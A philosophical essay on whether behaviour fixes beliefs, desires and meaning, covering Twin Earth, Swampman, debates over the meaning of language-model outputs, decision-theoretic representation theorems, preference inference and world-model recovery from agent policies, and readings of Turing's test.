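In *Meaning and reference*, Putnam (1973) argues against a theory that combines two assumptions. The first is that knowing a term's meaning is just being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a term's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it applies to. Putnam describes people who are identical in every respect, including their psychological states, but whose terms apply to different things. If such people are possible, the two assumptions can't both be true.

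In his most famous example, Twin Earth is just like Earth except that its rivers contain a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, Oscar lives on Earth and his exact duplicate lives on Twin Earth. Each calls the liquid around him "water". According to Putnam, Oscar's word refers to H₂O and Twin-Oscar's to XYZ. If a traveller brought Oscar a glass of XYZ and he said "That's water", he would be wrong, though Twin-Oscar would be right to say the same words about the same glass. (Human bodies contain water, so the two men can't be quite exact duplicates, but a metal that neither body contains would avoid this problem.)

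Given the same sights, sounds and tastes, Oscar and Twin-Oscar would make the same movements and sounds. If Oscar believes that water is wet and Twin-Oscar believes that XYZ is wet, they have the same behavioural profile but different beliefs. This is the same kind of counterexample as the two people who each gave the name "Alf" to the bearer of their own apple's properties. Someone who thinks behaviour settles attitudes can deny either that the two men behave in the same way or that referring to different things gives them different beliefs.

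### Whether fetching water and fetching XYZ are the same behaviour

Christopher Peacocke argued that Oscar and his twin behave differently, since Oscar drinks water and his twin drinks XYZ. Gaukroger (2016), in *Why Broad Content Can't Influence Behaviour*, replies that this difference comes from where they are. If someone secretly swapped them, Oscar would drink XYZ and Twin-Oscar would drink H₂O. She gives the example of a toaster that nobody has ever plugged in, which still has the power to make toast in the right circumstances. To compare what two things can do, we have to put them in the same circumstances.

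Tyler Burge tried to meet this condition by imagining both men on a spaceship that carries equal amounts of the two liquids. Chloe, who knows where each man grew up, is serving drinks. When Oscar asks for "water", she brings him H₂O, and when Twin-Oscar asks, she brings him XYZ. Burge concluded that their requests have different effects in the same circumstances. Gaukroger answers that the circumstances differ, because Chloe has different beliefs about the two men. If they changed places without her noticing, she would give each of them the wrong drink. She also learned where they came from by observing their locations, not what their thoughts were about.

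Gaukroger defends the view that broad content, which depends on a person's relations to the world, has no causal power over behaviour. She contrasts it with narrow content, which depends only on what the two Oscars have in common. If she is right that their behaviour is the same, and if broad content is part of what people believe, then behaviour doesn't settle what people believe.

The two men's actions still differ after a swap if we describe them by their aims. Oscar is still trying to drink water, even though he now drinks XYZ. But a description of their aims already includes what their thoughts are about, so a behavioural profile that contained it would settle their attitudes trivially.

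The defender might do better to say that only narrow content belongs to the attitude. Both men expect the clear liquid nearby to quench their thirst, and that expectation is enough to predict everything they will do. Gaukroger argues that someone who knows a person's narrow content and circumstances can predict at least as well as someone who knows the broad content. But people also want to know whether beliefs are true. Someone who found Oscar's diary on Twin Earth would need to know which liquid he meant by "water" to tell whether he was right that it freezes at 0°C. Behaviour might therefore settle the part of a belief that explains action but not the part that determines whether the belief is true.

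### Swampman

Davidson went further with an example of a duplicate that has no past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, produces a creature physically identical to Davidson. This Swampman greets Davidson's friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Twin-Oscar thinks about a different liquid from Oscar, but Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts at all, because thinking about dogs, for example, requires a history that leads back to dogs, and Swampman has never encountered anything.

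Davidson is also an interpretivist, but his view does not imply that agents with the same profile have the same attitudes. His interpreter considers how an agent came to respond as it does and what in the world it responds to, as well as how it would respond. Interpretivism has that implication only if the interpreter may use nothing but the profile.

Davidson did not object to Swampman's accidental origin as such. He thought an artificial creature could think once it had learned enough from dealing with the world. Swampman would presumably acquire thoughts over his first weeks, even though his conversation would sound the same on his first day as a month later. A functionalist could say that Swampman has beliefs from the start, because his inner states relate to each other and to his behaviour just as Davidson's do.

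The Swampman example is most convincing for attitudes that obviously involve the past. Swampman can't remember Davidson's friends, since he has never met them. The example is less convincing for the thought that 7 is greater than 5 or that it is getting dark. Even if Swampman has no memories and can't think about particular people, showing that he can't think at all requires a separate argument.

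### Davidson against Turing, and Kuczynski's answer

Davidson used the same idea against Alan Turing, who had proposed asking whether a machine's typed answers could pass for a person's. The questioner sees only the machine's messages. They may be coherent and seem to show knowledge of the world, but the questioner can't tell from them what connects the machine's word "dog" with dogs. Perhaps a programmer who understood English arranged the words, in which case the machine means nothing by its answers, even though they have a meaning.

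Davidson objected that the test leaves out too much outward evidence. He wanted the questioner to watch the machine respond to things they could both perceive. He also wanted to know its history, since a machine with a camera might print "That's a dog" at the right moments only because someone had programmed it to do so.

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, describes Robo-John, who behaves just like a man called John but came together by chance in a sandstorm. John can think about Plato because a causal chain connects him to Plato. Robo-John has no such connection, so when he says "Plato was wise" he isn't referring to anyone. Kuczynski accepts this but denies that it makes Robo-John unable to think, holding that a creature without such connections lacks some concepts but can still be intelligent.

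Kuczynski's main example is a brain in a vat that is just like an ordinary person's but has no normal connections to the outside world. It can't think about Plato or water. Kuczynski argues that it can still think that *there is* a four-legged creature moving about, because this thought doesn't depend on any particular animal. It would also understand what legs do and be as good at mathematics as the ordinary person. He says Einstein's brain-twin in a vat would clearly not be stupid. If it turned out that the brain could grasp no propositions at all without causal connections, Kuczynski would conclude that intelligence isn't the ability to handle propositions, rather than that the brain had no intelligence.

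Davidson could object that Kuczynski takes the brain's concepts for granted. Kuczynski says that understanding what a leg is requires knowing only its function, but knowing that legs support and move an animal requires concepts of support, movement and animals. If these also require contact with the world, the brain lacks them too. Kuczynski also mentions dreams of unicorns, but dreamers have spent their waking lives among real animals. Mathematics is a stronger example, since nobody learns that there is no largest prime by encountering primes the way they might encounter dogs. Kuczynski shows that Davidson needs a further argument to infer a lack of thought from a lack of referents. He doesn't claim that Turing's machine thinks, and he agrees with Davidson that responding in the right way would not be enough.

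### New names in text from language models

Language models learn to produce text by predicting how existing text continues. Some philosophers doubt that a model trained only on text could refer to anything, since it has never encountered the things its words are about. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people also refer to things they have never encountered. In their example, Lucy's only belief about Peano is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which she read on a website. The belief is false, since Gödel proved it, but Lucy can still refer to Peano because she picked up his name from a community that uses it for him. They think a model may be able to refer to things in the same way.

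In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald ask how far one can explain the meaning of language models' output without supposing that the models have minds. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if the photocopier produced it by accident, because its words derive their reference from the original. New sentences can also get their meaning in this way. A program might take a sentence about Shakespeare's birth and swap in another name from its data, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false and perhaps new, but it has a meaning because its words come from meaningful text and the program reliably preserves the grammar. Lederman and Mahowald think language models do something similar on a larger scale, because training on intelligible text leads them to produce intelligible text.

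New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although probably no one in the training data used it for him. They suggest a stricter test in which a model draws a new picture with typed characters, names its parts and then describes it using those names. They expected models to manage this but had not shown that models could do it reliably.

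They consider four groups of people whose intentions might give the name its reference:

- People who rate a model's answers during training may connect its words to the world. But Lederman and Mahowald expect models without this training to perform the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
- The model's makers may intend its outputs to have meanings, as a thermometer's maker intends its numbers to be temperatures. But if one team built a model for chatting and another built the same model only to measure the probability of sentences, it would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful text.
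- The user may intend the name to refer to whoever fits the description. But the same prompt could come from a random process, with no user behind it.
- Readers may give the name its reference by how they understand it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but it has to explain why marks that the wind makes in sand have no meaning even when people can read them.

The alternative is that the model itself intends the name to refer to Robespierre. Interpretivism, which Lederman and Mahowald call interpretationism, implies that a system has intentions if those intentions explain its behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks this theory might be true should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

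One answer from one model is weak evidence for this. The description also fits Saint-Just, who sat on the Committee with Robespierre and died on the same day. If "Marion Starlight" refers to one of them, further answers should show which, such as the answer to where she was born. Consistent answers would support the view that the model had a particular man in mind. If its answers changed from one conversation to the next, there might be no fact about whom the name referred to.

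### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject even the meaning that Lederman and Mahowald allow without intentions. Their argument has two premises:

1. What someone or something produces has a literal meaning only if the producer has certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have these attitudes.
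3. Therefore the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They think most people would say that Sita spoke falsely, because she meant the animal. They add that any marks could have infinitely many meanings, so a speaker's attitudes must connect her words to the conventions of a particular language. These attitudes can be implicit, and it is enough that her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

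To support the second premise, they point out that a model first breaks text into pieces that need not be meaningful units and turns them into numbers. It then learns which pieces tend to follow which. The same kind of program can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and they argue that it has no information about whether its numbers represent language. In their view, people find the outputs meaningful by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. This pretence is often useful. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, a reader learns more by taking "bat" to mean the animal.

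In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) reject the first premise. They describe a doctor who points at a room and says "She should receive her medication in two hours". He doesn't know that the patient he has in mind has changed rooms or that his watch has stopped. The nurse gives the medicine to the wrong patient at the wrong time, but can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. Similarly, people who say "tennis bat" when they intend to say "tennis racket" have still used the word "bat". According to Stone and Stojnić, words get their meaning from public conventions and from the history that connects each use to earlier ones. A chatbot's sentence can therefore be meaningful, and false, without the chatbot meaning anything by it.

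These examples show that a particular sentence can mean something its speaker didn't intend, but not that words could have a meaning if nobody had ever intended anything. Stone and Stojnić don't need the stronger claim, because people with intentions wrote the text that models learn from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful because they preserve an author's meaning, so the disagreement is about whether models preserve enough of it.

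Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model uses the same numbers for "bat" whichever meaning the writer had in mind. This is at most true of the model's first step. As Stone and Stojnić explain, today's models then compute different numbers for each occurrence of a word, depending on the words around it, and training pushes sporting uses of "racket" away from the others. A model can therefore treat the two meanings of "bat" differently, but separating them doesn't by itself connect either use to animals or sports equipment. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) finds a similar gap in the view that models inherit reference from their training data. The paper accepts that inheritance explains how a model's words are connected to earlier human uses, but adds that one still has to explain how the model's internal states could be about anything outside language.

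Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the two languages' texts were the same, a model trained on English* would end up with the same internal settings as one trained on English. They conclude that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns, not to whether text is intelligible. But English* is intelligible to its speakers, so the example varies only what the text means. Lederman and Mahowald's point was closer to the claim that a model trained on nonsense would produce nonsense, which the example doesn't refute.

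The example is also very similar to Twin Earth. Oscar's brain would have been the same if his rivers had contained XYZ, and most people conclude that the meaning of his word "water" depends partly on where he learned it, rather than that the word is meaningless. If a model's words can get their meaning from a community, the two models could give identical answers to every question, and what each answer was about would depend on whose texts the model had learned from.

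## Whether choices fix beliefs and desires

Oscar's surroundings may determine whether his word "water" refers to H₂O or XYZ, but they don't determine how sure he is that it will rain or how much he minds getting wet. Observers try to infer these beliefs and desires from what people do. But a choice depends on belief and desire together, as Chisholm and Geach pointed out, so an observer who is wrong about a person's beliefs can often still explain her choices by attributing the wrong desires to her as well. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, shows what an observer must assume to work out beliefs and desires separately.

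### How bets measure belief

Decision theorists represent a person's beliefs as probabilities and her desires as utilities, numbers that measure how much she values each outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, they multiply the utility of its outcome in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, and add up the results. On this theory, a rational person chooses an act with the highest expected utility.

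In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described how to recover both sets of numbers from choices. His method starts with an event that the person doesn't care about in itself, such as the toss of a coin. Suppose she would rather win a holiday than a book, but doesn't mind whether she gets the holiday on heads and the book on tails or the other way round. She must then think heads and tails equally likely, so Ramsey can use the coin to measure her desires. If nothing has a utility of 0 and £100 has a utility of 1, and she likes £40 as much as a coin toss for £100 or nothing, then £40 has a utility of 0.5. If she likes £15 as much as a toss for £40 or nothing, £15 has a utility of 0.25. Ramsey can then use these utilities to measure her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between £15 for certain and a bet that pays £100 if it snows and nothing otherwise, her probability for snow must be 0.25.

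The statistician Leonard Savage proved a more general result in 1954. He assumed that a person's preferences among acts meet certain conditions, for instance that anyone who prefers f to g and g to h also prefers f to h. Such a person chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, and only one set of probabilities fits her preferences. Her utilities are unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. Results like this are called representation theorems.

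A representation theorem shows how to describe an agent's choices, but not what produces them. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that one may be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random, although such an agent need not have learned anything about the world.

### Two people who rank every bet alike

The probabilities in Savage's theorem are unique only if we assume that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. Without that assumption, two people can have very different beliefs and still agree about every bet. Suppose A thinks rain and dry weather equally likely and values £x at x in both. B is 80 per cent sure of rain, but money is worth four times as much to her in dry weather, perhaps because she stays at home when it rains and has little to spend it on.

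| | A, rain | A, dry | B, rain | B, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value of £x | x | x | 0.625x | 2.5x |
| Probability × value | 0.5x | 0.5x | 0.5x | 0.5x |

A bet that pays £4 in rain and £10 in dry weather is worth 2 + 5 = 7 to A and 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 25 = 7 to B. The products in the last row are the same for both people, so they will agree about any other bet too. We could give B any other probabilities, provided that neither is zero, and adjust the value of money in each state to compensate.

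Since A and B have the same preferences among bets, B's preferences meet Savage's conditions if A's do. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same whether or not it rains will conclude that both give rain a probability of 0.5, and will be wrong about B.

New evidence doesn't reveal the mistake. Suppose A and B both see a barometer fall, which they think is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather. A's probability for rain rises to 2/3 and B's to 8/9. Multiplying each probability by the value of a pound in that weather gives A 2/3 for rain and 1/3 for dry weather. It gives B 8/9 × 0.625 and 1/9 × 2.5, or about 0.56 and 0.28. A pound in rain counts twice as much as a pound in dry weather for both, so they still rank every bet alike.

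A's and B's bets don't settle what they believe, but other behaviour would distinguish them. Suppose each will receive £10 whatever the weather, and someone offers to keep the rain away for a small fee. If A doesn't care about the weather for its own sake, he has no reason to pay. B does, because the £10 is worth 25 to her in dry weather and only 6.25 in rain. If B refused, one could suppose that she also likes rain for its own sake, and that this is worth 18.75 to her, which cancels the difference. But then she would pay if she were due £20, because the difference would be 37.5. A and B would also give different answers if someone asked them how likely rain was and they wanted to be candid.

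### Inferring goals from a complete policy

An observer has more to work out if the agent may be irrational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a program that tries to learn what a person wants by watching her. They suppose that the program already has her full policy, meaning what she does in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. The program must divide this policy into a reward function, which specifies how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all her good sense and biases.

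Suppose a woman always takes the stairs instead of the lift. She may value the stairs at 1 and the lift at 0, and choose whatever she values most. She may value the stairs at −1 and the lift at 0, and choose whatever she values least. Or she may value nothing and follow the rule "take the stairs". All three descriptions predict the same behaviour, and any policy, however complicated, has three such descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, there is some planner (a way of turning rewards into choices) that would produce that policy from that reward function. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore cannot use the policy to rule out any reward function.

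Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy the same. Observers can remove other ambiguities by watching a rational agent in many environments. They can't remove this one that way, because a perverse planner can turn the wrong reward into the right behaviour in every environment. The mistake could also be harmful. Whatever a machine does to serve the woman, it does at least half as badly as it possibly could under some reward function, and her behaviour doesn't rule out that this function is hers.

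Choosing the simplest description does not reliably pick out the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A planner and a reward together generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But adding a short instruction to a program for the policy is enough to describe the agent as a rule-follower with no goals, or as one that values doing exactly what the policy says, so these descriptions are almost as simple as any can be. The pair with the reversed goal is barely more complex than the original, because it adds only two minus signs.

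They also argue that a realistic account of a person would be much more complex than these. It would have to specify, for example, how much irrelevant numbers affect what she will pay for things, and why they affect her more when she is buying chocolate than when she is buying wine. They present this as a conjecture, and it depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true account was the shortest to write. But the problem would remain even if the true account were the simplest. The reversed account would be only a few symbols longer, and that is a poor reason to attribute one set of desires to someone rather than the opposite set.

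Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. Later work by Richens and colleagues, and by Bellot, Richens and Everitt in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), assumes that an agent pursues a known goal well and shows how much its behaviour then reveals about its beliefs.

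The reversed agent is a doubtful counterexample to the claim that behaviour settles attitudes. If desiring something means being disposed to bring it about, as Stalnaker holds, nobody could desire the lift and reliably take the stairs whenever both were available. Similarly, a chess program that stores a low number for each good move and picks the lowest plays as well as one that stores high numbers and picks the highest. Few people would say that the first program wants to lose, and the sign of its numbers is just a convention its programmer chose. The goalless rule-follower is harder to dismiss, because an agent that compares outcomes may really work differently inside from one that only follows a rule.

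### Charity and further behaviour

Donald Davidson's principle of charity tells interpreters to make an agent as rational as the evidence allows. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2012), Dietrich and List give an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who likes big apples takes the medium one from a bowl with a large, a medium and a small apple. When there are only a medium and a small apple, he takes the small one. No single ranking of the apples explains both choices, but it would be uncharitable to call him irrational. He is presumably being polite by not taking the biggest apple available.

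The principle of charity rules out interpreting the woman as always doing what she values least. It doesn't distinguish A from B, because both maximise expected utility perfectly. It also doesn't fully explain the guest's choice, since he might be following a rule of manners, hoping for his host's approval, or ranking apples differently depending on what else is in the bowl. Dietrich and List would look for more evidence, including what he says about his reasons.

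Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, discusses how to do this with animals that cannot speak. Without limits on interpretation, one could say that an animal screamed because it wanted to eat an eagle and thought screaming would make the eagle drop dead. Bennett relies on two limits. An animal's beliefs must be connected to things in its environment that it can detect, and its desires must stay fairly constant unless its condition changes, as when it has just eaten. Both would help with B. If the forecasts she has seen give rain an even chance, an observer has some reason to doubt that she is 80 per cent sure of it. And if she values money more in dry weather today, she should still do so tomorrow.

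Scientists who study animals often follow an economy rule, crediting an animal with no more sophisticated thought than its behaviour requires. If a chimpanzee makes the sign for a rake, they may say that he wants another chimpanzee to bring it, but not that he also wants the other to *think* that he wants it. Bennett used to accept this rule but came to see it as only useful advice. It works because most minds on this planet happen to be fairly simple, and it might fail on another planet, or even with young children. When two explanations predict different behaviour, he says, researchers should find or provoke behaviour that fits only one of them.

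Suppose an animal calls whenever it sees a dark patch in a clear sky. It may be responding automatically to the patch, or it may want to protect its group and think that a predator is near. An experimenter can vary the circumstances. If the animal also calls in response to dozens of other sights, sounds and smells that have only in common that they are evidence of a predator, Bennett thinks we may say that it believes a predator is near. The inference isn't quite secure, because the animal could be like Armstrong and Mindermann's agent, which has a rule and no goal. The rule "call whenever there is evidence of a predator" covers all the same calls without mentioning belief.

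It is even harder to show that the animal wants its companions to *believe* something. If they always crawl under a bush when it calls, it may only want them to crawl there. If they run, freeze, climb or dig, depending on where they are, it may only want them to avoid being eaten. Bennett therefore imagines an object that the companions can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts. If a call about this object leads them to do each of these things at different times, the simplest thing the call's effects have in common is that the companions have learned the object is near. He admits that perhaps no actual animal's behaviour meets this standard.

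Bennett's method requires rival explanations to predict different behaviour in some situation, but he considers one pair that doesn't. An animal might lack the number concept four, or it might have the concept but be unable to use it except to compare groups, which it could do without the concept. Bennett prefers the first explanation unless a good theory of the animal's thinking gives a reason to add both the concept and something that blocks its use. This is an ordinary appeal to simplicity, and it works because the two additions together make no difference to the animal's behaviour. He leaves open whether a true attribution of belief describes something inside the animal or only a complex pattern in its behaviour.

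### Typical causal roles and Elliott's mice

David Lewis proposed another way to limit interpretations. On his version of functionalism, a mental state is the physical state that typically has the right causes and effects in a population. A paralysed man who never winces can be in pain if he is in the physical state that makes most people wince. Similarly, B might be surer of rain than A, whatever she bets, because her brain is in the state that typically goes with being surer of rain. On this view, two people with the same behavioural profile can therefore have different attitudes if one of them is an exception to the typical pattern of causes and effects.

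Elliott, in *Of Mice and Madmen*, argues that the proposal leaves almost everything open. He imagines six mice, each with five neurons of type a or b. The first mouse has five a-neurons, the second has four, and so on down to the sixth, which has none. The three with mostly a-neurons behave in one way and the three with mostly b-neurons in another. According to mouse psychology, there are just two mental states, each of which typically causes one of these kinds of behaviour, with at most one exception. The obvious interpretation puts the first three mice in one mental state and the last three in the other.

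But we can swap the third mouse with the sixth. All but one of the first, second and sixth mice still behave in the first way, and the other group mostly behaves in the second. Similar swaps can put any mouse in either group. If typicality is all that matters, all these interpretations fit perfectly, so there is no fact about which mental state any mouse is in.

For humans, Elliott imagines Lennie, who is in a certain brain state, and George, who isn't. He defines a new state that covers the same people as the old one, except that it includes George instead of Lennie. Among billions of people, this swap makes no difference to what is typical, so the new state is as good a candidate for a given belief as the old one. By repeating the swap, someone could ascribe any consistent set of beliefs and desires to anyone. Lewis made the population even larger by including people in similar possible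 worlds. He had a general reason to do so, since a theory of belief has to cover beliefs that nobody has actually held.

Elliott considers two repairs. The first is to prefer interpretations with fewer exceptions. This gives the obvious answer for the mice, but it also favours removing the paralysed man from the group of people in pain, and typical roles were supposed to keep him in it. The second is to prefer natural physical states to artificial ones such as "this state, unless you are Lennie". Lewis had used naturalness to limit what beliefs can be about, whereas this repair uses it to limit which brain states can be beliefs. The requirement seems sensible, since nobody in medicine would take seriously a state that singles out Lennie. But brains differ, and after an injury one region can take over another's work, so the belief that it will rain may not correspond to a single natural state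 in everyone. Elliott also doubts that anyone can say precisely what makes one brain state more natural than another. He still doesn't reject functionalism, but he thinks its defenders must revise how they define mental states.

### Beliefs and desires in economics

Many economists avoid these questions by denying that beliefs and desires are anything beyond patterns of choice. In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a "mindless economics", in which two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists use broken pots as evidence, but their theories are about the people who used the pots. Dietrich and List also see no reason for economists to use only choices as evidence, when they could consider what people say and perhaps brain measurements.

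One argument for the reality of mental states has three premises: the best theories of economic behaviour refer to beliefs and desires; scientists treat as real whatever their best theories refer to, unless they have a special reason to doubt those theories; and economics is a science like any other. If all three are true, beliefs and desires are as real as electrons, which physicists also know only through their effects.

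This supports the view that A and B have beliefs, but not that every difference between two sets of numbers is a real difference in belief or desire. Dietrich and List accept that many utility functions fit the same choices, and that most economists think it meaningless to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another. So we still need a reason to think that A and B differ more as two people do than as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. One reason is that they give different answers and have different attitudes to stopping the rain. But these are further behaviour, so the argument counts against people who look only at choices among bets, not against those who think that a whole behavioural profile settles what someone believes. A dispositionalist can agree that beliefs are real and hold that they are dispositions.

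### Recovering a model of the world

An observer who knows an agent's goal can learn much more about its beliefs from its choices. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments. As circumstances change, the agent switches from one treatment to the other at the point where it expects equal utility from both. An observer who knows its utilities can therefore solve an equation for how effective it believes the treatments are.

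Richens and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Their agent receives a goal as an instruction and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
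- The agent has at least two actions, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- The agent can see which state it is in, and it doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for instance, it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as a perfect agent would.

An observer who knows the agent's policy can then estimate the probability that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70 per cent of the time. The observer gives it ten pushes and asks it either to ring a bell first and then open the door at most r times, or to flash a light first and then open it more than r times. The robot's first action shows which result it is aiming for.

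When r is 6, the chance of at most six openings is about 35 per cent, so a perfect robot flashes the light. When r is 7, the chance of at most seven is about 62 per cent, so it rings the bell. The switch shows that seven is the median number of openings, which is possible only if P is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes, the range would be only about 0.01 wide. Repeating this for every action and every pair of states gives a complete model of how the environment changes. If P̂ is the estimate, its error satisfies

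|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10 when n is 50 and about 0.02 when n is 1,000. So if an agent keeps up its standard over long enough sequences, its policy must contain an accurate model, even if the agent often fails. The model may still be badly wrong about rare events, because an error of 0.01 is large compared with a probability of 0.001.

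The theorem applies only to agents with goals that take several steps. An agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action must know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that we can infer nothing definite about the probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent always acts perfectly.

They also tested the method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the assumption about competence. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that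 choose partly at random, though for random choices δ must be below 1/2. It also shows that competence at far fewer goals is enough.

The assumption about competence serves the same purpose as equal prizes in Savage's theorem. Suppose the robot cared twice as much about succeeding with few openings as about succeeding with many. When r is 6, it would ring the bell, because twice 35 per cent is more than 65 per cent. An observer who didn't know about this preference would infer that P was about 0.6. The competence assumption excludes this robot if δ is small, because the robot chooses a result with a 35 per cent chance over one with a 65 per cent chance. But to know that δ is small, an observer must know how well the best possible agent would do, which depends on the environment that the method is supposed to reveal.

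### Which beliefs the model includes

The recovered model gives the probability that each action will lead from one state to another. Richens and colleagues' main theorem recovers the true probabilities, which a competent agent's policy must reflect but which may differ from the agent's own estimates. To recover the agent's beliefs, they instead assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible *by the standards of its own model*. The same procedure then recovers that model, even if it is false. But this assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently, so it can't also show that the agent has beliefs.

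The theorem applies to anything with the right policy, whatever goes on inside it, so it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan or knows what the model contains. It also doesn't cover beliefs that don't concern the results of actions, such as beliefs about who built the door or whether its colour is a trope.

Some beliefs about causes are missing too. Suppose a lamp and a heater always come on together. An agent can pursue its goals perfectly by knowing how likely each action is to lead to each combination of on and off, without knowing which device switches on the other. That knowledge would matter if someone disconnected the two. *Math for AI safety* sets out an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to such changes. If an agent does nearly as well as possible whenever someone alters one part of its environment, its responses determine an approximate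 model of what causes what.

Behaviour in a single environment reveals less. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work and how patients' blood pressure varies with the results. They construct two causal models that agree about everything it has seen. In both, treatment 1 succeeds in 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 in 40 per cent, so the AI should prefer treatment 1. But the models differ about patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. In one model, treatment 1 succeeds in 80 per cent of these patients and treatment 0 in 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds in 40 per cent and treatment 0 in 80 per cent. An observer who has watched the AI treat only ordinary patients can't tell which model it has, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose for patients on the drug.

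In this example, the observer could find out by giving the AI such a patient, since its response is part of its behavioural profile. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer cannot tell from watching an AI's behaviour whether it believes its decisions are fair or harmful. On their account, these beliefs also depend on the AI's causal model, and different causal models can fit the same observations.

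## The same answers produced by different processing

Bets and other choices can leave it unclear what someone believes or wants. It can also be unclear whether something that answers every question sensibly has any beliefs at all. Two speakers might give identical answers, one by thinking about each question and the other by looking up replies that somebody else wrote. If only the first understands the conversation, behaviour doesn't even settle whether an agent has a mind.

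### Turing's game and what it was for

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) is about whether machines can think. Turing thought it absurd to answer by surveying how people use the words, so he replaced the question with one about a game. An interrogator exchanges messages with an unseen man and woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place. The machine does well if the interrogator makes the wrong identification as often as when the man played.

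Turing meant success in the imitation game to be enough for thinking, but not necessary. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might similarly think in a way that made it bad at imitating people.

Philosophers disagree about why success in Turing's test should be enough to credit a machine with thinking. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, sets out two common readings and rejects both. On the behaviourist reading, Turing was defining thinking as a kind of behaviour. On the other, which James Moor defended, thinking consists of inner processes, and success is good evidence for them. Proudfoot argues that a behaviourist could have just given the machine tasks, without deception or a human rival. Against the second reading, she points out that Turing agreed with the mathematician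 Max Newman, who said in a 1952 radio discussion that the test didn't allow anyone to "go behind the scenes".

Proudfoot starts instead from a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. She compares this to the view that an object is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. On her reading, a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game with no restrictions on topic. *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) discusses Peter Millican's reading, which is that Turing was warning against prejudice. Turing's remark fits both readings, since it is about when people *regard* something as intelligent.

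The interrogator sees only typed messages, so two machines with the same behavioural profile would have the same chance of convincing her. If one of them could think and the other couldn't, a machine could succeed in the game without thinking, whichever reading is right.

### Intelligence as a capacity

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block improves the behaviourist's definition of intelligence before trying to refute it. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others.

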